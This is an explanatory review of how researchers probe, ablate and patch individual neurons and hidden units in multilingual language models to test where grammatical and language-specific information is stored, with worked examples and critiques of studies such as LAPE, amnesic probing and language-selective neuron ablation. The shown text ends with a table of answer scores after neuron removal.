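# Neuron-level interventions in language models as evidence for how linguistic and cross-lingual information is stored

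## Neurons, probes, ablation and activation patching

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next token in a text. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Most models learn from text in many languages. In a neuron-level intervention, a researcher switches off, raises or swaps the activity of chosen internal units while the model processes a text, and measures how the predictions change. This requires access to the model's internal numbers, so researchers run nearly all of these experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

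Much of the work concerns how one network handles many languages. In an example from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues' *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), a model that processes "cat" in English and "chat" in French might map both words to one internal representation of the animal, or it might have a separate representation for each language. Sharing would take fewer parameters. For instance, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) that a network could learn grammatical number once rather than once per language. This efficiency is a reason to expect sharing, but it doesn't show that sharing occurs. The output can't settle the question either, because a model with separate machinery for French could produce the same correct sentence as a model with shared machinery. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron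 Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the internal organisation of these models an open question.

### The transformer layer and the residual stream

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and a stack of layers then updates that vector, each layer by adding to it. The running vector at a token position is called the *residual stream*.

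A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward network, which many papers call the MLP, then works on each position separately. If $h^{i-1}$ is the residual stream after layer $i-1$, the next layer computes

$$\tilde h^{i} = h^{i-1} + \text{Attn}(h^{i-1}), \qquad h^{i} = \tilde h^{i} + \text{FFN}(\tilde h^{i}).$$

This account comes from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out some rescaling steps for simplicity. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities.

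The final vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of each attention and feed-forward part. This makes interventions practical, because a researcher can remove or change one term and let the model finish its computation. The later terms then change too, because the later layers receive a different input.

### What counts as a neuron

The feed-forward network is where most papers look for neurons. In its plain form, as Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, set it out, it computes

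$$\text{FFN}(\tilde h) = \text{act}(\tilde h W_1)\, W_2 .$$

$W_1$ is a matrix with *d* rows and 4*d* columns, $W_2$ has 4*d* rows and *d* columns, and act is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A *neuron* is one column of $W_1$ followed by that function. Its activation is a single number that scales the matching row of $W_2$, and the scaled row is added to the residual stream.

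Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and is at (1, 2). A neuron with input weights (1, 1) gets the score 1 + 2 = 3, and ReLU leaves it at 3. If the neuron's output weights are (0.5, 0), it adds (1.5, 0), and the stream moves to (2.5, 2). Setting the activation to zero would leave the stream at (1, 2).

Most recent models, among them the Llama and Gemma families, use a gated form with a third matrix:

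$$\text{FFN}(\tilde h) = \big(\text{act}(\tilde h W_1) \otimes \tilde h W_3\big)\, W_2 ,$$

where ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights, and its activation is the product of the two scores, one of which has passed through the nonlinear function. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, draw attention to a consequence: the activation can be strongly negative, so the same neuron adds its output vector in one context and subtracts it in another. Give the toy neuron a second set of input weights, (1, −1). The second score is 1 − 2 = −1, the activation is 3 × −1 = −3, and the neuron now takes (1.5, 0) away.

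Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active whenever the first factor, act($\tilde h W_1$), exceeds zero, so the toy neuron is active in both versions even though its effect on the stream has reversed. LLaMA-2 has about 352,000 neurons at 7 billion parameters and 2.29 million at 70 billion.

The word *neuron* is also used more broadly. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to one output dimension of any component, which gives a layer of the BERT-base model 768 neurons. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, likewise mean the 768 coordinates of the vector that multilingual BERT produces for a word. Below, *neuron* refers only to the feed-forward kind, and a coordinate of the vector that passes from layer to layer is called a *hidden-state unit*. Zeroing a neuron removes one contribution to the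 residual stream, while zeroing a hidden-state unit erases one coordinate of everything the earlier layers have added.

Neurons also have a drawback as units of meaning, which is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Switching it off to study Korean would disturb the rest as well. A *sparse autoencoder* offers a substitute. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as

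$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $v_i$ is a fixed direction of length one, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that direction in this vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. Training penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any given token. Each direction is called a *feature*. A researcher can intervene on a feature much as they would on a neuron, by setting its $f_i$ to zero or to a higher value and putting the sum back into the model. Features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, but they come from an extra network with its own training data and errors.

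### Reading information out with a probe

A *probe*, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. It is the oldest of these tools and does not intervene on the model. A linear probe computes $\hat y = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$.

To probe for the language of a text, a researcher can collect a few thousand short English and Italian texts and label each with its language. One of them might be "The Colosseum is in", an example prompt from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). The model processes every text, and the researcher saves the residual stream at the last token after, say, layer 10. The classifier is trained to predict the labels from most of the saved vectors, and the result is its accuracy on the rest. To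 study single units, the researcher can compare the classifier's weights on different coordinates or search for the small group of coordinates that best predicts the label.

A probe is trained separately from the language model and does not change how the model runs. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sees this separation as the method's main weakness, because nothing in the procedure tests whether the model uses what the probe finds. High accuracy may reflect information left over from an earlier step that no later layer uses.

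### Switching a component off

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution and measuring how the output changes. To *zero-ablate* a neuron, a researcher first runs the intact model on "The Colosseum is in" and records the probability of "Rome". The researcher then runs the same prompt again with the neuron's activation set to zero before it is multiplied by the output weights, so all later layers compute from the altered residual stream. The difference between the two probabilities is the neuron's effect on this prompt. The same procedure works for a thousand neurons at once, a feature, or a whole layer.

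*Mean ablation* replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a set of reference texts instead of with zero. The researcher first runs the model on those texts to compute the average, then uses it in the second run on the Colosseum prompt. If the neuron's activation is 3 on this prompt and 2 on average, mean ablation keeps most of its usual contribution and removes only the part that sets this prompt apart from the reference texts. More generally, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes information that varies across the reference set and preserves information that is constant across it. The choice of reference texts therefore matters in multilingual work. If they are all English, the average still includes whatever the neuron contributes to English text in general, but if half are English and half Italian, the average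 lies between the two languages and mean ablation removes the difference between them. Using zero is simpler, but zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) remarks, and the choice of replacement can change a result.

### Copying an activation from another run

An ablation of any kind is a blunt instrument. While the model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect, among other things, that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. A component that matters for any of these will show an effect when it goes. *Activation patching* narrows this down by taking the replacement from a run on a second, carefully chosen prompt:

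1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save the activation at one layer and one token position. The expected continuation is "Paris".
2. Run the model on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", without any change, and record the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the activation at the chosen place with the saved one. Everything after that point computes from the new value.
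4. Compare the two runs on the target prompt. A move from "Rome" towards "Paris" means that the copied activation carried information about the landmark and that later layers used it.

Dumas and colleagues write the overwriting step as $h_{i}^{(j)}(T) = h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$, meaning that at layer $j$, the vector at position $i'$ of the source $S$ replaces the vector at position $i$ of the target $T$. The positions may differ, which is useful when the prompts are in different languages and break into different numbers of tokens. Researchers usually repeat the procedure for every layer, and often for many positions and prompt pairs. The *indirect effect* of an internal component is the change in output when that component alone is altered and the input stays the same.

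The components that activation patching can identify depend on how the two prompts differ. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts share their language and grammar, so comparing them cannot pick out components that deal only with those. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest "Il Colosseo è dentro" as another source for the same target. This prompt keeps the landmark but changes the language, so the patch locates where the model represents the prompt's language. It does not pick out the components that recall the landmark's location, to the extent that the two languages share them.

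### Measuring the damage

The probability of one word is a fair measure for one prompt. To find out what an intervention does to a language as a whole, researchers measure how well the model predicts long texts in it. The *negative log-likelihood* of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it: near zero for a token the model was almost sure of, large for a surprise. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average over a text of *N* tokens:

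$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

For a text of two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the average negative log-likelihood is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. If an ablation halves both probabilities, the perplexity doubles to 8. Raw increases can mislead when languages start at different perplexities, because four extra points double a perplexity of 4 but raise a perplexity of 40 by only a tenth.

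Many of the multilingual experiments remove *language-selective neurons*, whose activity differs markedly between one language, or a few, and the rest. Papers often call them "language-specific". A researcher might choose them by LAPE (language activation probability entropy), a score that is low when a neuron fires mostly for one or two languages. The natural way to lay out the results is a *damage matrix*. Its rows are the sets of neurons removed, its columns are the languages tested, and each cell gives the loss of performance. Here is an invented one for Italian and Japanese, in points of added perplexity, from a model that starts at 10 in both:

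| Neurons removed | Italian text | Japanese text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Italian-selective | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| 1,000 Japanese-selective | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| 1,000 random | +0.2 | +0.3 |

The top row shows that removing the Italian-selective neurons raises the model's perplexity from 10 to 16 on Italian, but only from 10 to 10.4 on Japanese. In the middle row, removing the Japanese-selective neurons raises perplexity much more on Japanese than on Italian. Large numbers on the diagonal and small ones off it indicate damage that stays within one language.

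The bottom row is the *random control*, the same intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Without it, a reader could not tell whether the 6-point rise for Italian depends on which neurons are removed or would follow from removing any thousand. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing against random components of matched size in any test of this kind. They also define a specificity score, the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. The score is 6.0 / 6.4, or 0.94, for the Italian-selective neurons and 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, for the random ones.

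Even a perfect diagonal would not show how much the two languages share. The researcher picked these neurons because their activity differs between languages, and did not intervene on the ones that are equally active in both. A model could have a thousand neurons for Italian, a thousand for Japanese and several hundred thousand in common, and still produce this table.

### What "stored in these neurons" can mean

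The claim that a language or a fact is located in certain neurons can mean any of three things, and each needs a separate experiment to test it.

The weakest claim about a set of neurons is that the information can be read from them. A probe is enough to support this claim, because it concerns only what an outside classifier can recover. It would hold even if the model did not use those neurons.

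Neurons are *necessary* for a behaviour if ablating them impairs it. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before it. If the probability of "Rome" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is 0.75. A high score does not show what the neurons store. Neurons that keep the residual stream at a workable scale would be necessary for Italian and for everything else, and it would be odd to say that they store Italian. The other columns of the damage matrix are therefore needed to check whether the damage is specific to Italian.

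Neurons are *sufficient* for a behaviour if activating them produces it. To test this strictly, researchers replace everything outside the chosen set with reference values and measure how much of the behaviour remains. More often, they patch the neurons or force their activity up while the rest of the network runs normally, which overstates how much the neurons do on their own.

A component can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the prompt is replaced with random words, restoring that neuron's original activation is enough to bring "Prize" back. Restoring the attention component alone is not enough, because "Peace" is still missing. Removing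 either one from the original run breaks the completion, so the attention component is necessary but not sufficient. When two components do the same job in parallel, either is sufficient, and ablating them one at a time would show that neither is necessary.

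## What probes can and cannot show

The first large study of whether languages share units for grammar relied entirely on probes. Stańczak and colleagues examined two multilingual models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R (in two sizes), across 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense. For each category in each language, they trained a linear probe on the last layer's vectors and searched for the 50 hidden-state units that best predicted the category. On average, two languages shared about 20% of their units for a category, or ten of the 50. Two random sets of 50 from multilingual BERT's 768 units would share about three.

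In multilingual BERT, 40% of the 666 language pairs shared more units for grammatical number than chance would explain, but none of the 105 pairs did for mood. Languages of the same genus, such as the Baltic languages, shared more units, as did languages with more training text. Stańczak and colleagues took the results as support for their hypothesis that the models encode the same grammatical function in the same units across languages.

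They did not alter any unit, though, so their result shows only where a classifier can find grammatical number in French and in Spanish. To support a claim about how the model produces a French plural, they would also have to show that the information comes from the model rather than from the probe's own training, and that the model uses it.

### Information that comes from the probe

A probe with enough parameters can learn the task itself and use little information from the model. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives an extreme case, in which a language model writes captions from the output of a fixed image encoder. Formally, the language model is a probe on the encoder, but nobody would take its fluent captions as evidence that the encoder represents English grammar.

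In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how much of a probe's score could come from memorising. Their *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. If the real task is to sort words into 45 parts of speech, "dog" might always get label 17 and "run" always label 3. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can only predict them by learning them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

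They tested this on ELMo, an English language model that predates BERT. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two score about the same on the real task, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorising. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may just make it easier to recognise which word is present.

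*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible model for the control task only memorises each word's label. The control task is therefore an odd comparison for a task in which context matters.

The objection that probes may memorise words is weak against Stańczak and colleagues. They used linear probes and kept all forms of a dictionary word in the same part of the data, so a probe could not get a test word right by having seen it in training.

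### Information that the training task does not need

A model can also contain information that does not help it do its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a case where they knew in advance that the information was useless. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version, they kept only the roughly 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in this set, it cannot help a model classify the pairs.

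A probe could still predict tense from the resulting sentence vectors. For one architecture, it separated past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same architecture was trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, accuracy was 82.9%. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, but was again nearly the same whether or not tense varied in training.

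Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task from strings of the letters *a* and *b*, in which the model had to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller models retained less of this information, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason models keep it.

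These were small recurrent and bag-of-words models with one narrow task. A language model learns to predict words, and tense or number often helps with that, so it is hard to build a training set in which a grammatical property is useless. A more direct test is to remove the property from a trained model and see whether its predictions get worse.

### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT on English text. Their removal method, *iterative nullspace projection*, starts from a linear probe. If the probe's weights form the vector $w$, the method replaces each activation vector $h$ with

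$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w .$$

Suppose $h$ is (1, 2) and $w$ is (1, 1). Then $w \cdot h$ is 3, $w \cdot w$ is 2, and $h'$ is (−0.5, 0.5). The probe's score is zero for this and every other projected vector. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researcher trains a new probe on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with 41 labels, each round can remove up to 41 directions. The model then predicts words from the resulting vectors.

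Elazar and colleagues first worked with BERT's last layer and let the model see the word it had to predict. A probe could find the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Removing this information did not hurt word prediction, with accuracy going from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the drop in prediction accuracy, though six data points are too few to reveal much besides a very strong correlation.

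So phrase boundaries could be read from this part of BERT, but it did not need them to predict words. This finding depends on whether the word to be predicted is hidden, as it is in BERT's training. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Removing information from the middle layers had the largest effects, so what a probe finds in the last layer may only be left over from those layers.

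How far to trust the positive results is another matter. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the removals. For dependency labels, which mark relations such as subject and object, iterative projection removed 779 directions in total. BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates, so very little can have survived. *Mean projection* is gentler. For each label it computes the average vector of the words with that label, subtracts the average of all other words, and removes that one direction. Here is BERT's word prediction accuracy after each removal, from a starting point of 94.12%:

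| Property removed | Iterative projection | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 |

With iterative projection, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those drops are not evidence about grammar. With mean projection, targeted removal always did more harm. BERT does seem to use all three properties, but the apparent importance of dependency labels falls from 85 points of accuracy with iterative projection to 15 with mean projection. With LEACE, a third method that provably removes all linear information about a property, it is 7. The size of the effect evidently depends as much on the method as on the model.

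*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) explains why removing a concept with a probe tends to remove too much. For example, suppose a classifier predicts a person's profession and ignores gender, and a probe for gender is trained on data in which the two are correlated. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probe will give some weight to profession even if the gender information alone would allow perfect accuracy, because the extra weight widens the margin between the two classes. Projecting out the probe's direction then also disturbs the profession information, which makes the classifier worse. Someone interpreting this result as in amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using gender.

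Removal can also take too little. The projections delete only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may recover the property from a nonlinear trace. A property the model uses would then look unused, whereas removing too much makes an unused property look important. Elazar and colleagues removed only 36 directions for phrase beginnings and saw no drop, a result that could reflect incomplete removal but not excessive removal.

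Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tried to measure both errors using subject-verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should be "locks", because "boy" is singular. They intervened on the subject's number, then used separate probes, trained on other data, to score the result from 0 to 1 on completeness and selectivity. Completeness measures whether the subject's number changed as intended. Selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's, measures whether the number of the distracting noun "keys" stayed the same. In the last layer, iterative projection scored 0.33 on completeness and 0.78 on selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the vector to the "plural" side instead of erasing number, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

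Canby and colleagues conclude that replacing a value is far more reliable than removing it, though they recognise that part of the gap may come from the measurement. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so the probes used to check the interventions have never been given anything like a vector with number erased, and their output on one is hard to interpret. It is also somewhat circular to use probes to grade interventions that are supposed to make up for the weakness of probes. This matters less here because the probe is only used to detect whether a vector has changed, and the claim about what information the model uses rests on the model's own predictions.

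### From directions to individual units

All of these removals act on directions spread across the whole vector, but Stańczak and colleagues make a claim about particular units. Choosing those units adds another difficulty.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways to rank the 768 hidden-state units of multilingual BERT by their importance for a grammatical property. The first ranks them by the size of their weights in a linear probe. The second, the Gaussian method, assumes that each unit's values follow a bell curve and repeatedly adds the unit that most improves a probe's predictions. The third, their own, trains no probe. It averages the vectors of, say, all past-tense words and all present-tense words, and ranks the units by how much their two averages differ.

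The Gaussian ranking gave the best probing results for small sets of units. But these results depended on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking. In some cases, a Gaussian probe using its lowest-ranked units beat a linear probe using its highest-ranked units.

Antverg and Belinkov then changed the units and looked at what the model wrote. Zeroing the units was uninformative because in most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 with no effect on the output, and the errors that did appear were mostly common words or stray punctuation. So they shifted the chosen units from their average for one grammatical value towards their average for the other. They counted a success when the model produced the same word with the other value, such as "made" for "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 units from the probe-free ranking succeeded for 37% of the words,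 while zeroing the same number succeeded for none.

The Gaussian ranking, which had looked best for small sets in the probing test, mostly came last here. For Spanish number in the final layer, its success rate levelled off at 16% after 140 units, while the linear ranking reached 23% with 150 and the probe-free ranking 40% with 80. However, the probe-free ranking has a built-in advantage. The shift moves each unit in proportion to the difference between the two averages, and this ranking selects the units with the largest difference, so it moves the vector further than the others do. Its lead over the linear ranking disappeared in XLM-R. The Gaussian ranking did poorly in both models, which is better evidence that the units useful to a probe need not be the ones the model uses.

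The choice of ranking also affects how much the languages appear to share. With the probe-free ranking, Spanish and French had 70 of their top 100 units for number in common in layer 7, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian ranking rarely showed much consistency between languages. Stańczak and colleagues chose their units with a greedy search like the Gaussian method's, though with a different probe, so their 20% could be an underestimate. It could equally include units that BERT doesn't use. Even if BERT uses a unit in both languages, the unit's activation might rise for plurals in one and fall in the other. Settling this requires interventions in several languages. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) used interventions and reports shared units for agreement in models that predict text from left to right.

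Recent work finds the same gap between decoding and causal effect in newer models and with other units. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features. Ablating features chosen partly by their activity flipped the model's behaviour in only 17.6% of cases, but this was nearly three times as often as ablating the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear map recovered each concept's broader category in all four models tested. Intervening along the recovered directions controlled the predictions of two Llama models fairly well, but those of Qwen3 14B only weakly. Good decoding in one model is therefore a poor guide to what an intervention will do in another.

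### Academic subjects and languages in three models

A probe may also succeed where no set of neurons is dedicated to the property. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) report such a case in *Decodable but Not Detachable* and contrast it with languages. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total. One set of texts contained exam questions in four subject groups: quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other contained English, Spanish, Chinese and program code.

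For each neuron $n$ and each domain $d$ they computed $M_{d,n}$, the average size of the neuron's activation regardless of sign, and from it the domain's share:

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}} .$$

A neuron with averages of 0.7 for Chinese and 0.1 for each of the other three domains has a Chinese share of 70%. A neuron without any preference has a share of 25% for each of the four domains. Armstrong and colleagues call a neuron strongly selective if its largest share exceeds 60%. The score ignores sign, so it would miss a neuron that adds its output vector in Spanish and subtracts it equally strongly in English.

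They tested what the neurons do by ablating them. They first set aside the 0.1% that are most active overall, since removing those harms everything. They then zero-ablated the 2% of neurons with the highest share for a domain, about 9,200 in Mistral, and subtracted the damage caused by a random control ablation. This gives a damage matrix for each model and set of domains.

For academic subjects, a linear probe identified the group with more than 85% accuracy, yet no neuron passed the 60% threshold. For languages and code, 1.14% of neurons passed in Qwen, 0.65% in Llama and 0.84% in Mistral. Removing a domain's top 2% of neurons raised the negative log-likelihood on that domain by an average of 1.82 nats (natural-log units) in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 6 in Qwen and 29 in Mistral. The average effect on the other three domains was within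 0.06 nats of zero. In the most extreme case, removing Mistral's Chinese-selective neurons raised the negative log-likelihood by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English.

The absence of selective neurons for subjects is consistent with the high probe accuracy. A linear probe can add up thousands of slight preferences, so even a neuron with a biomedical share of 30% helps a little. The experiment does not show that the models ignore the subject of a question, because Armstrong and colleagues removed neurons rather than the direction that the probe reads. Information spread thinly over the whole layer may still affect the answers.

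They describe the damage for subjects as flat, which is too strong. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 12.1 to 18.1 percentage points on that subject and 3.1 to 7.6 on the others, depending on the model. They put the ratio between the two at no more than 2.4 in any model, but the model that lost 3.1 points on the other subjects must have lost at least 12.1 on the targeted one, a ratio of 3.9 or more. Some of the damage does seem to be selective, even though no neuron in the subject experiment passed the 60% threshold. The threshold also did not determine which neurons they removed in the language experiment. The four sets of 2% add up to 8% of the network, but at most 1.14% of the network passed, so at least six in seven of the removed neurons fell short.

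The contrast between subjects and languages also rests on two different measures. The measure for subjects is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which changes only when another answer overtakes the right one and cannot fall much below chance. For languages, it is the negative log-likelihood of running text, which changes with every small shift in the model's predictions and has no upper limit. A drop of 15 points therefore cannot be compared directly with a rise of 2 nats. Measuring the likelihood of biology and history texts would have given a fairer comparison.

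Another reason to discount the paper's most striking figures, ratios of up to 595 to 1 between damage on and off the diagonal, is that their denominators are close to zero. In two of the three models the off-diagonal average is negative, which means slightly less damage than from random neurons. In Mistral it is 0.006 nats, so an increase of 0.006 would halve the ratio. The absolute numbers are better evidence, because damage of several nats on one domain and almost none on the rest is a large and specific effect.

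Armstrong and colleagues also gave the damaged models 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English-selective | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code-selective | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
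| Spanish-selective | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese-selective | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code-selective neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than removing random ones did. With 150 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, and there was only one random set per model. Qwen scored 5 points higher with random neurons removed than when intact, which gives some idea of the noise. The effect of removing the code-selective neurons exceeds this noise in all three models, but most of the smaller differences do not.

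The code neurons also matter a good deal for mathematics, which would be a fifth column in the damage matrix. The four existing columns suggest that these neurons matter for little besides code, but a set of neurons can be called specific only relative to the tasks tested. The code neurons may respond to digits and operators, or to step-by-step procedures. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

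Armstrong and colleagues attribute the whole pattern to the training data. Chinese and English share few tokens, so training on each would adjust a separate group of neurons, while biology and physics questions share most of their English vocabulary and would adjust the same ones. This is plausible, but they did not vary any model's training data, and subjects differ from languages in many other ways. Their one attempt to explain a specific result this way is unconvincing. Compared with removing random neurons, removing Chinese-selective neurons lowered the mathematics score by 10 points in Llama, 1.3 in Qwen and not at all in Mistral. They attribute these differences to the presumed amount of Chinese mathematics in each model's training data, but one would then expect the largest effect in Qwen, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. A proper test would train otherwise identical models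 on data mixtures with controlled amounts of vocabulary overlap between domains.

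## Removing the neurons that are selective for one language

The language experiment by Armstrong and colleagues belongs to a line of work that began in 2024. These studies differ mainly in how they select the neurons to remove, and that choice strongly affects their conclusions. Researchers have used three selection methods in turn, with the second and third each meant to correct a fault in the one before.

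### Counting how often a neuron fires

Tang and colleagues introduced LAPE, which scores a neuron by how unevenly it fires across languages. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model, in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. For each neuron and each language $k$ they estimated $p^k$, the probability that the neuron is active on a token of that language. They then divided these seven rates by their sum and computed the entropy of the result:

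$$p'^k = \frac{p^k}{\sum_m p^m}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k} p'^k \log p'^k .$$

Suppose a neuron fires on 70% of French tokens and on 5% of the tokens in each of the other six languages. These rates add up to 1, so dividing by their sum leaves them unchanged, and the entropy is −(0.70 ln 0.70 + 6 × 0.05 ln 0.05), or about 1.15 nats. A neuron that fires equally often in all seven languages gets the highest possible score, ln 7, or about 1.95 nats.

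Dividing by the sum also gives a score of 1.15 to a neuron that fires on 7% of French tokens and 0.5% of tokens in each other language, even though it is nearly always silent. Tang and colleagues therefore select a neuron only if its score is among the lowest 1% and its firing rate in at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all firing rates (0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2). The neuron counts as selective for every language in which it passes that threshold. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the result depends heavily on these settings, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses cutoffs between 1% and 5%.

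Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that the score also depends on which languages are compared. For example, a neuron that fires on 60% of French and Spanish tokens and 5% of tokens in the other languages scores 1.31 and counts for both French and Spanish. Without Spanish in the comparison, the same neuron would score 1.08 and count only for French.

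Tang and colleagues set the neurons selected by LAPE to zero and measured perplexity on a million tokens per language. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, removing one language's neurons raised perplexity on that language but had little effect on most others. They also tested other ways of selecting 1% of the neurons or parameters. Selecting neurons by average activation instead of firing rate caused some damage to other languages, such as to Spanish when they removed the Indonesian set. Selecting the neurons that fire more than 95% of the time for a language gave no clear pattern, nor did selecting parameters that change little when the model trains further on one language. Removing LAPE-selected neurons had similarly language-specific effects in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2.

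The clearest exception was Chinese and Japanese, where removing the neurons for either language damaged the model's performance in both. The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 25%. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because the languages share characters, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) also gives script a larger role than linguistic structure.

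Sharing between languages is much more visible in the text that the models write. Tang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 general questions in six languages and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows four of the languages:

| Neurons removed | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
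| Chinese-selective | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese-selective | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
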